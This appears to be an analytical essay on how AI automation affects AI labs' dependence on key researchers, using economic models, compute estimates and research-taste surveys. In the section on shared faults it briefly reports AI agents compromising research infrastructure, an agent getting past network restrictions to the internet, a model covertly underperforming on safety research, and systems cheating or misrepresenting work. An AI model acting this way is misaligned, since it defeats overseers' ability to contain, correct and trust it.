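The constant-elasticity formula counts direction-setting as an amount, but a program that loses its research director may get the same number of decisions from a successor and find that they are worse. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model around quality. Its name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger although thousands of other parts had worked. Leaving out machinery and buildings, output in the model is

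output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everything goes perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's mistakes. Because the qualities multiply, a good worker is worth more among other good workers. For example, take ten tasks that would yield 100 units if all went perfectly. If nine have a quality of 0.9, replacing a worker with a quality of 0.9 on the tenth by one with 0.8 costs 3.9 units. If AI raises the other nine to 0.99, the same replacement costs 9.1 units. In both cases, however, the firm loses 11 per cent of its output. Better AI execution makes the departure costlier in absolute terms, but it doesn't increase relative dependence as it did in the 100-day project.

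Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. Tadepalli makes the same point about Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. In Tadepalli's own model, quantity can't replace quality across research as a whole, but it can within each task, where many mediocre attempts count as much as one excellent one. If choosing research directions is a single task, enough mediocre AI copies could replace Radford at it. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether copies can make up for a lack of taste.

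Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's limited time. Once a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which they call the focus mechanism. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through the algebra, assuming that the quality of a task is proportional to the worker's ability and the hours spent on it. Suppose a research lead divides each week equally between choosing problems, judging results, writing code and scheduling runs. If AI takes over the code and the scheduling at the same quality, the lead can spend twice as long on each remaining task and do it twice as well, so output quadruples. Output would rise even if the AI did its two tasks only slightly more than half as well as the lead had.

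If the lead leaves and the successor is 10 per cent less able at every task, output before automation falls by 34 per cent, because the drop in quality affects all four tasks. After automation it affects only two, and output falls by 19 per cent. Because output is now four times as large, that 19 per cent is more than twice the old loss in absolute terms. These figures probably overstate the gain from automation, since spending twice as long on a decision seldom makes it twice as good.

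In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may automate several at once even if the technology improves smoothly. The essay adds that employers gain most from automating the last task in a job, because they need the worker until then. One reader commented that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans is more cautious about the final stage. Once full automation becomes credible, a worker may be contributing more than ever, but the employer also has a better alternative, so the effect on pay is hard to predict.

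### How many people a leader needs

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, asks what happens to everyone else. In this model a laboratory has one leader, whose judgment C is fixed and who divides a limited amount of attention between projects. If the leader divides it as well as possible, the laboratory produces

output = C^(1−β) × X^β

where X is all the execution the laboratory pays for and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution. AI has two effects on the number of staff. It makes execution cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but people do a smaller share of each piece of work. At first the increase in work can outweigh the loss of tasks, and later it can't. Team size rises at most once and then falls at most once. If AI can eventually do all of the execution, the peak comes when it does a share

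s* = (β − r) / [β(1 − r)]

of the work, where r is the cost of an AI doing a task divided by the cost of a person doing it. If r is larger than β, the team never grows at all.

With Fourie's benchmark values of β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the team is largest when AI does 93 per cent of the execution. The laboratory then employs 6.5 times as many people under the leader as it did at the start, up from 2.2 times when AI did half the execution. After that the team shrinks fast, to 2.5 times its original size at 99 per cent, and at 100 per cent only the leader is left. A program could therefore hire steadily for years while AI took over nine-tenths of its execution, and this hiring would not mean that its staff were safe from automation.

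Fourie forecasts that research teams in the most easily automated fields, pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, will peak in size around the middle of 2028 if adoption is eventually complete and lags capability by six months to two years. If adoption instead levels off between 80 and 100 per cent, a peak has only an even chance of occurring. Artificial intelligence ranks tenth of the thirty fields Fourie scored for how little physical work they involve. The data so far neither support the model nor count against it. Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025 among 2,279 research leaders and their 36,186 preprints, but few researchers were using coding agents by then.

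The falling part of Fourie's curve describes the leader's staff. Output depends on the leader in the same proportion at every level of automation, because the production formula has constant elasticity with ρ = 0. If a successor has half the leader's judgment and the laboratory keeps the same amount of execution, output falls by 24 per cent whether AI does none of the execution or all of it. But as the team disappears, so do the colleagues who might have taken over. Fourie also worries that if people learn judgment by doing execution, automation will leave fewer people who have it. The best human replacement would then be further behind the leader, and losing the leader would reduce output more.

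The number of workers per manager follows a different path in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), first falling and then rising as AI does more of the workers' tasks. Managers in that model help with problems workers cannot solve, while Fourie's leader divides attention between projects. A research lead does both, so neither model reliably forecasts how many people one lead in an AI company will direct.

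### When jobs change along with the technology

All these calculations assume a fixed border between direction-setting and execution. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and lets the firm move that border. If AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the final output, so the firm can gain by giving AI a step that people do better. Suppose checking takes two hours and AI builds and runs an experiment correctly nine times out of ten. A person spends an average of 2.2 hours on checking before getting a good result, then one hour interpreting it, for a total of 3.2 hours. If AI also interprets the result, and does so correctly eight times out of ten, the whole chain succeeds 72 per cent of the time and checking takes 2.8 hours on average. The program saves time by handing over the interpretation, even though a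 person can do that step in one hour and checking an AI that did only that step would take an average of 2.5 hours.

AI could therefore take over part of a senior researcher's role before it has better judgment. Demirer and colleagues found signs of such chains in data on how people use AI at work. Similar steps occur in many occupations, and people were more likely to give a step to AI in occupations where they also gave it the neighbouring steps. The model also implies that better AI may make little difference to a firm until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, and then the firm suddenly reorganises.

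Firms also decide who does the remaining human work. A program could give all of it to one research director or divide it among several specialists, and it would depend much less on any one specialist than on the director. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a firm may keep a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated work. An AI program that did this would keep its research leads but lose their likely successors.

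Retraining, by contrast, can reduce a program's dependence on key researchers. Suppose 10 of a program's 100 researchers set direction and 90 carry out the work. AI takes over execution, and the 90 learn to set direction as well as the original 10. Losing five of the original group now removes 5 per cent of the program's direction-setting capacity instead of 50 per cent. If the 90 are only a tenth as good as the original group, the loss is 26 per cent. Tadepalli's model assumes that researchers can move to the remaining human tasks and do them all equally well, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to hold for research taste. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, points out that people get better at one task by doing related ones. Workers may therefore keep doing some work that a machine could do, because it makes them better at the work it can't. For example, running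 a few experiments by hand may slow a research lead down in the short term but improve their judgment of later results.

AI may also take on direction-setting gradually, before anyone leaves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) includes firms in which human workers take their hardest problems to an AI, so automation need not start with junior work. In the 19-day project, suppose AI takes over half the direction-setting and does it ten times as fast as people did. Five days of human decisions remain, the project takes 14.5 days, and losing half the people adds 5 days, a delay of 34 per cent. AI has to do about 89 per cent of the direction-setting before the delay falls to the original 10 per cent. But faster AI increases the dependence again. If one day of human decisions remains and AI does everything else a hundred times as fast as people did, the project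 takes two days, and losing half the people makes it 50 per cent longer.

The value of the remaining human work depends on whether AI gains new tasks quickly enough to offset its growing speed at the old ones. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. By METR's measure, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the work left to people would shrink to a tenth in about eleven months. But Tadepalli's estimate comes from 96 software and research tasks, ranked by how long they take a skilled person. A research director may need only ten minutes to decide to abandon a line of work, and AI could learn to complete months-long projects before it can make that decision well.

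## The argument that copyable AI researchers make individuals replaceable

Once AI can make such decisions about as well as a research director, a program that loses its director no longer has to find a successor. It can start another copy of the model. The argument that copying ends a program's dependence on particular people has four premises:

- An automated researcher can match the person who leaves on the tasks that matter.
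- The program can afford to run as many copies as it needs.
- Copies do not resign, join rivals or need years of training.
- What the staff know passes into models, logs and documents, so the program keeps it when they go.

Copying AI researchers could reduce both the slowdown after a person leaves and the time it takes to replace that person. If the copies are as good as the person, the slowdown ends once they take over. If they take over after three days, a 10 per cent slowdown sets the program back about seven hours, compared with 1.2 months if the slowdown lasts a year.

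### Whether a copy can match the person

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

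A system that can do an intern's work can't necessarily replace a key researcher, though. In the six months before OpenAI's report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. A program that replaced its best debugging engineer with copies of such a system would need another engineer to check the copies' work.

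The AI copies don't have to be as good as the researcher at everything, as long as colleagues can do the remaining tasks. The colleagues should have time for those tasks, because AI has also taken over most of their own work.

### What a million researchers would cost

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They count this as one researcher's working day, so dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Because the token count could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million.

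The calculation counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what it needs to serve customers. Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The 500,000 tokens are what models produced in the time available, whether or not their work matched an expert's. An expert-level system might need to reason for much longer. In the table, the three rows that use all the computing power show Chan and colleagues' range, and two added rows use much harsher assumptions.

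| Share of computing power used for research | Tokens per researcher-day | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 200 million |
| 100% | 500,000 | 20 million |
| 100% | 5 million | 2 million |
| 1% | 5 million | 20,000 |
| 1% | 50 million | 2,000 |

If the program had only 1 per cent of the computing power assumed in the central estimate, and each day of work took a hundred times as many tokens, it would still have 2,000 automated researchers. To replace five people, it needs only enough copies to do five people's work. So the estimate could be far too high without weakening the argument, provided each copy is good enough.

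Costs may also fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, through both better software and better chips. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power they use. A program with a fixed number of chips could then run about a sixth fewer copies.

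So far, companies run far fewer than a million AI researchers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, about 3 per cent of the $62.5 million a year in Meta's reported offer to a single researcher. If agents could do that researcher's job, cost would not prevent a company from using them instead.

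### Copies do not leave

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave a frontier company to start a competitor. Trammell adds that in some models of economic growth this would speed up technological development tremendously.

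New copies also don't need years of education or an introduction to the team, because they start with the same weights as existing copies and the program can give them the same code and experiment logs. The co-inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' study had lost a partner they had learned to work with over many projects. A new copy with the old one's logs could continue such a partnership the same day, to the extent that the logs record what the partners had learned.

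A program benefits only if it controls the model. A start-up that rents its automated researchers from a larger company can lose all of them when the supplier changes its terms. Owning the weights removes that risk, but a thief who copies them gets the researcher too. Still, a developer with its own weights and chips can keep a useful model for as long as it likes, even after releasing a newer one, whereas a human expert eventually retires.

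### What the program keeps when people go

When an engineer repairs a failed training run by hand, colleagues may learn only that it works again, but if an agent does it, the log can contain every command tried and every result. The program can give that log to other agents or train its next model on it. As agents do more of the work, the program therefore records more of the knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on their own working methods.

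OpenAI has some evidence that agents already supply this kind of knowledge. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. Researchers used to ask engineers why the company's systems break, and they now seem to get much of that knowledge from agents. The evidence on office hours is anecdotal, and more reliable systems could also have reduced the number of questions.

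Logs record what people did better than they record why people decided against something. A research director who rejects a proposal after ten minutes may leave one line in a chat, and tacit knowledge is never written down. A program could try to capture more of this judgment by asking an AI system to predict the director's decisions, then comparing the predictions with what the director decided and how the projects turned out. Nuclear weapons designers acquired their judgment in a similar way. But a system would probably need many examples, and a director makes few large decisions in a year and may wait months for the results.

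The program also keeps only the expertise it has captured before a researcher leaves, so a company that expects to automate a researcher's job next year is still vulnerable if the researcher resigns before then.

### A million competent researchers and one excellent one

Many models of AI progress treat researchers as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality, A, with the equation

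dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. Their central value for λ is 1.40. Suppose a program has 2,000 researchers and loses five. Labour falls by 0.25 per cent and progress slows by about 0.35 per cent. If it had the equivalent of two million researchers, the same five departures would slow it by less than 0.0004 per cent.

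These losses are tiny because the equation treats the five as average, so it can't show whether a program can replace exceptional people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as does Tadepalli, who gives Radford as an example.

Large numbers can make up for a lack of excellence if research consists of many independent attempts. Suppose an excellent researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain breakthrough within a year, and a competent one has a chance of one in a million. The probability that at least one of n competent researchers finds it is

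1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is each researcher's chance. About 105,000 competent researchers would match the excellent one, and a million would have a 63 per cent chance of success.

But the program also has to recognise the breakthrough. Suppose each of the million proposes one idea, and the program can test only 1,000 of them. If it chooses at random, its chance of success falls to one in a thousand. To do as well as the excellent researcher, it would have to choose a hundred times better than chance, which requires the research taste it was trying to do without. Using many researchers therefore works best when ideas are easy to check, for example when a program can time every version of a piece of code and keep the fastest.

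The attempts may not be independent either. Trammell considers this a severe limitation at present, because copies of a model have much the same biases. He argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, so copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could be limited in the same way even if each were as smart as Einstein. In the extreme case where every copy has the same idea, a million copies are no more likely to find the breakthrough than one. Trammell expects this to change, since neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, and AI teams could eventually think more diversely than human ones. A program could also combine models from several developers, but it would then depend on those developers.

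### How much research can go on at once

Some work has to wait for earlier work, however many researchers are available. Trammell gives the example of trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and usually repeat the process several times. Similarly, in AI research, if each round of experiments takes a week and its design depends on the results of the last, twelve rounds take twelve weeks whether there are ten copies of an AI researcher or ten million.

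Researchers working at the same time also have to avoid duplicating one another. Two factories with the same equipment produce twice as many goods, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced little more than one. Trammell therefore adds a limit to the usual models:

effective research input = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelisation technology)

Research inputs here include labour and equipment. Parallelisation technology is anything that lets a program divide, coordinate and recombine research, such as an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or the agent teams that Anthropic has developed. Copies are probably easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects the switch to automated researchers to raise the limit considerably, but only once. After that, the program has to keep improving the technology to use more copies.

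This limit weakens the claim that millions of copies would produce enormous progress, but it makes most individuals easier to replace. If a program can run two million copies but has useful work for only 10,000, an idle copy can replace a researcher of similar ability without loss. The exceptions are people who can raise the limit, for instance by splitting a problem into parts that agents can solve separately. Finding work for another 10,000 idle copies could contribute more than anything such a person could have done alone.

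Nobody knows how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Trammell suggests finding out by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee. The copies had the employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The company also had enough extra computing power to run them without taking any from experiments. A resignation would hardly matter in such a company, because copies of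 the person would remain. However, a program with plenty of automated researchers may still not have enough chips to test their ideas.

Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. The researchers estimated that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but they were very uncertain. Even a 20-fold speedup is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. The interviews took place in March 2024, and Forethought found the participants through its own contacts. It considers their views most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

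The researchers expected AI to help most with small experiments, which are often limited mainly by the time people spend writing code. However, some techniques work only in large models. One researcher said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A thousand small trials could therefore lead a program to discard a method that would have worked in a large model.

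The interviewees disagreed about how much a program could gain by choosing experiments better. One said that many people are already good at this and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, so copied AI researchers might find more of those. A third expected substantial gains once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

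Economists have tried to measure whether labour can replace experiments. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method uses the way companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and a company can easily use one instead of the other, it will buy much more compute per employee. In its simplest form, their equation is

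ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. This equation gives the higher of their two estimates, 2.58. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Labour and compute are then good substitutes, and a large supply of AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

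Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ by counting experiments close to the size of the best current models, instead of raw compute. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a frontier model needs a hundred times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the data, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they could not use staff instead. This method gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour produces no progress unless the program can also run more experiments.

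Both calculations use the same spending, but they give opposite answers because raw compute became cheaper relative to staff while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The data for the estimate of 2.58 are somewhat better, but adding training compute to that equation changed σ, which should not have happened if the equation were correct. Both calculations also treat all employees as equally good, so they can't show whether average researchers could replace an exceptional one.

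If experiment compute limits progress, a program depends less on the labour of any one person. Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5 and the two at first matter equally. Losing a tenth of the labour then lowers output by 5 per cent. If the program increases labour a hundredfold with copies but cannot run more experiments than before, losing a tenth of the labour lowers output by only 0.1 per cent, because most of the researchers, human or automated, would be waiting for results.

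People who choose the experiments are an exception to this argument. A program might have enough chips for 100 trials a year. If 20 per cent of the research lead's choices succeed but only 10 per cent of the successor's do, the lead's departure cuts successes from 20 a year to 10. Faster coding can't make up the difference, because the chips limit the number of trials. The program can avoid the loss by using an AI system that chooses as well as the lead, or by getting enough chips to run twice as many trials.

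### Faults that every copy shares

Human researchers seldom all become unavailable at once. If each of twenty people has an independent 5 per cent chance of being absent in a given month, the program will almost never lose all of them together. If one model does the work of all twenty and the program has a 5 per cent chance each month of having to suspend it, the average loss is the same, but the program loses all of that labour at once in about one month out of twenty.

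OpenAI has partially stopped work in this way several times. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and it restricted the model to higher-security research environments.

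Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to its other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline, so researchers apparently found other uses for most of the freed chips. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

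The figures show where the computing power went, not how much OpenAI learned from it. Experiments on older models may have been less useful, and OpenAI says meeting the new standards delayed frontier research at great cost. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The allocation data also mostly cover models in training, so they don't show how well OpenAI could have replaced Astra as a researcher.

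A later pause came closer to removing the automated researchers themselves. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An agent needs tools to write code and run experiments, so the pause probably deprived OpenAI's researchers of their best assistants. It lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that it did not quite meet the company's safety standards.

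Governments can also make a model unavailable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June 2026, that prohibited all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, while its other models remained available. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days.

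The order stopped the foreign employees from using the model. They kept their jobs and their knowledge, but a researcher who steers a hundred agents can do much less without those agents. As a program's staff do more of their work through one model, a rule about who may use it becomes more like a rule about who may work there.

A shared fault can also reduce the quality of the work without stopping it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. In a team of twenty people, colleagues may notice if one person's results are worse than their own, but comparing twenty copies with the same weakness would not reveal it.

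A short suspension of a model can delay a program less than the loss of a key researcher. A program that stops completely for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's autumn pause, loses 11 days of progress, while losing a researcher whose absence slows it by 10 per cent for a year sets it back about 36 days. Suspending a model is worse only if the suspension lasts longer or happens repeatedly. A program can also prepare for a suspension by keeping a backup ready, either an older model or one from another developer with different weaknesses.

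Human researchers are another backup, as long as they can still do the work. Chan and colleagues warn that as people become less involved in AI research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. If only a dozen employees can still run a large experiment without agents, the program depends on them whenever it has to suspend its models.

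## The argument that research judgment becomes the scarce input

Agents can run an experiment with little supervision, but deciding which experiments get the chips still takes research taste. If chips are scarce, the people with the best taste could determine more of a program's progress than before.

### What research taste consists of

Research taste includes predicting results. A researcher who has seen several changes to the training data help a small model and do nothing for a large one will expect little from the next change that helps a small model, but a newcomer may be excited by it.

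To choose which experiments to run, a researcher has to predict their results and also judge how much knowing each result would improve later decisions. Nobody learns anything from an experiment if everyone already knows the result. Suppose that scaling up an idea takes 50 units of compute and brings a gain worth 100 units if the idea works, which has a 40 per cent chance. If the program can't test the idea first, it should drop it, because scaling it up would lose 10 units on average. But if a small trial that takes 2 units can show reliably whether the idea works, the program can do the large run only when the trial succeeds. It then gains 0.4 × (100 − 50) − 2 = 18 units on average, so the trial is worth running even though it will probably show that the idea doesn't work.

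Researchers also need to know when to give up on a run or a method, because they waste computing time if they wait too long and abandon good ideas if they quit too early. A run that looks bad after two days may recover, and a method that has failed five times may need only one more fix.

Researchers aren't always good at all of this. A cautious researcher might predict results accurately but never propose anything new, while a colleague with many original ideas might be unable to tell which are worth testing. A program can pair the two, but then it depends on both.

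### How taste builds up and goes out of date

People acquire taste mainly by following experiments, their own and other people's. As the field moves on, that experience becomes a worse guide. Someone who learned which tricks help a small chatbot may be wrong about which ones help an agent that works for days. Taste therefore behaves like a stock of capital, which grows with investment and shrinks with wear:

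taste next year = (1 − d) × taste this year + g × experiments followed

Here d is the share of a person's taste that goes out of date in a year, and g is how much they learn from each experiment.

The speed of AI research makes good judgment valuable, but in this simple model it also limits how long any one person's past experience gives a program an advantage. Suppose a research lead leaves, and the successor follows the same experiments the lead would have and learns equally fast. The gap between them shrinks by the share d each year, because the lead's older experience loses value. If d is 50 per cent, half the gap remains after one year and a quarter after two. In a field that hardly changed, the successor would stay behind for much longer.

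Some of what researchers learn lasts longer, such as the habit of checking whether a gain comes from a fault in the test. People also differ in how fast they learn, and a successor with a lower g may never catch up. Agents could lower g for everyone if they run the experiments and report only the outcomes. A lead who reads a thousand one-line summaries may learn less than one who follows fifty experiments closely.

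### From scarce chips to scarce judgment

The argument that a few people's judgment becomes the scarce input starts with limited compute for experiments, which researchers at leading companies already expected to be the main constraint. Once AI automates execution, a program has more ideas than it has the compute to test, so its results depend on choosing well among them. People differ widely in how well they choose, and choosing is the part of research where AI systems are furthest behind. The program's results therefore depend more on a few people than before.

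Suppose a program has enough compute for 100 experiments a year. Its staff used to have time to prepare only 100 ideas, three of which would work. The program could test them all, so any research lead would have found the same three. Agents now prepare 10,000 ideas, 300 of which would work, but the program can still test only 100. A lead who chooses at random will again find three on average, while one whose choices succeed 9 per cent of the time will find nine. To find nine without the better lead, the program would need enough compute for 300 experiments.

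Research judgment includes knowing when to stop an experiment, as well as choosing which ones to run. The next table shows what happens if the program can recognise a failing experiment and stop it after a quarter of its run, which frees compute for others.

| How the program runs its experiments | Successes if 3% of choices work | Successes if 9% of choices work |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every experiment to the end | 3 | 9 |
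| Stops every failing experiment after a quarter of its run | 11 | 28 |
| Does the same, but also stops a third of the good ones by mistake | 8 | 20 |

A lead who chooses experiments at random but stops failures early finds more good ones than a lead who chooses three times as well but runs every experiment to completion. The advantage disappears if the first lead also stops a third of the good experiments.

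AI may first take over some of the decisions about when to stop an experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) observe in *Takeoff Forecast* that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. They expect AI systems that can code as well as the best engineers to watch these runs and end them once the result is clear. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

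Kokotajlo and Lifland expect choosing experiments to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Programs can easily collect code and check whether it works, so they can train models on many coding tasks with clear right answers. Checking whether a research proposal was a good one is much harder. Even so, Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15 per cent chance that the first AI to fully match the best coders will also be about as good as the best researchers. People have often been wrong about which skills would be hard to automate.

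### How much researchers differ

The AI Futures Project has tried to put numbers on taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste and predicts that AI will automate coding first. At the centre of the model is a multiplication:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments a program can run, given its coding labour and compute. Discussing the model in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland said that someone with five times as much research taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute. Lifland recalled from the results that unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast, because the program would still have the same chips and taste.

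*AI 2027* assumes that a company's best researchers have about three times as much research taste as its median researcher. This estimate rests partly on a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person rather than the median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 for choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall factor of four. They also based the estimate on conversations with researchers and on differences in pay.

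The later model sets the research taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. In 2026 Lifland raised this to 4, partly because of early results from a test of research taste, and two other forecasters at the project used 4 and 4.35. The estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because the forecasters work together and rely on much of the same evidence. A later survey for the model had only 12 respondents.

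People who answer such surveys also have trouble separating skill from luck. Suppose 200 equally good researchers each make ten large bets, and every bet has a 10 per cent chance of success. The median researcher will have one success, but two or three researchers will probably have at least four. Their colleagues might conclude that these people have four times as much taste as the median researcher, even though all 200 are equally good. Small experiments are a better guide to skill because each researcher makes many more choices.

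There is also some doubt about whether researchers can recognise good taste. In *TASTE*, an August 2026 paper, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score research proposals written by an AI system. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who scored the same pair agreed only 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgments they felt strongly confident about. It reached 83 per cent when they had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, but this was based on only 19 comparisons.

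If good taste were a single skill that most experienced researchers shared, they would have agreed more often at the start. However, the proposals may have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank reliably. Safety research also often concerns future systems, so it gives researchers fewer clear results to learn from than work on making training cheaper does. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers, and those in the minority could still be right.

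Even if the estimate is correct and the best researcher's taste is three or four times the median, a program that loses that researcher can usually promote someone much better than the median. The AI Futures Project assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The table uses that assumption, with the best of a thousand researchers at 3.7 times the median, to estimate how much less the successors' choices would yield.

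| Who leaves and who takes over | Group of 1,000 researchers | Group of 20 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The best leaves, and the second best takes over | 11% less | 18% less |
| The five best leave, and the next five take over | 17% less | 32% less |

In the group of 1,000, a lead whose choices succeed 9 per cent of the time would be replaced by someone whose choices succeed about 8 per cent of the time, so the program would lose about one success in nine. The loss is larger in a small group. A program with thousands of researchers may therefore depend heavily on a few of them if only 20 know enough about its largest training runs to take over. The loss could also be larger than the table suggests if a few people are far better than a lognormal distribution predicts.

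Large differences in taste make a program dependent on a few people only if those people also make a large share of the decisions. The AI Futures Project's model averages the taste of everyone at the company, as if each researcher chose an equal share of the experiments. If the best of 1,000 researchers left, that average would fall by only about a quarter of 1 per cent. One critic of the model has objected that the best people add more than this because they can set the direction for others. If the best researcher chose every experiment and then left, the loss would be the full 11 per cent, even if the second-best researcher took over.

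### How long people might keep the advantage

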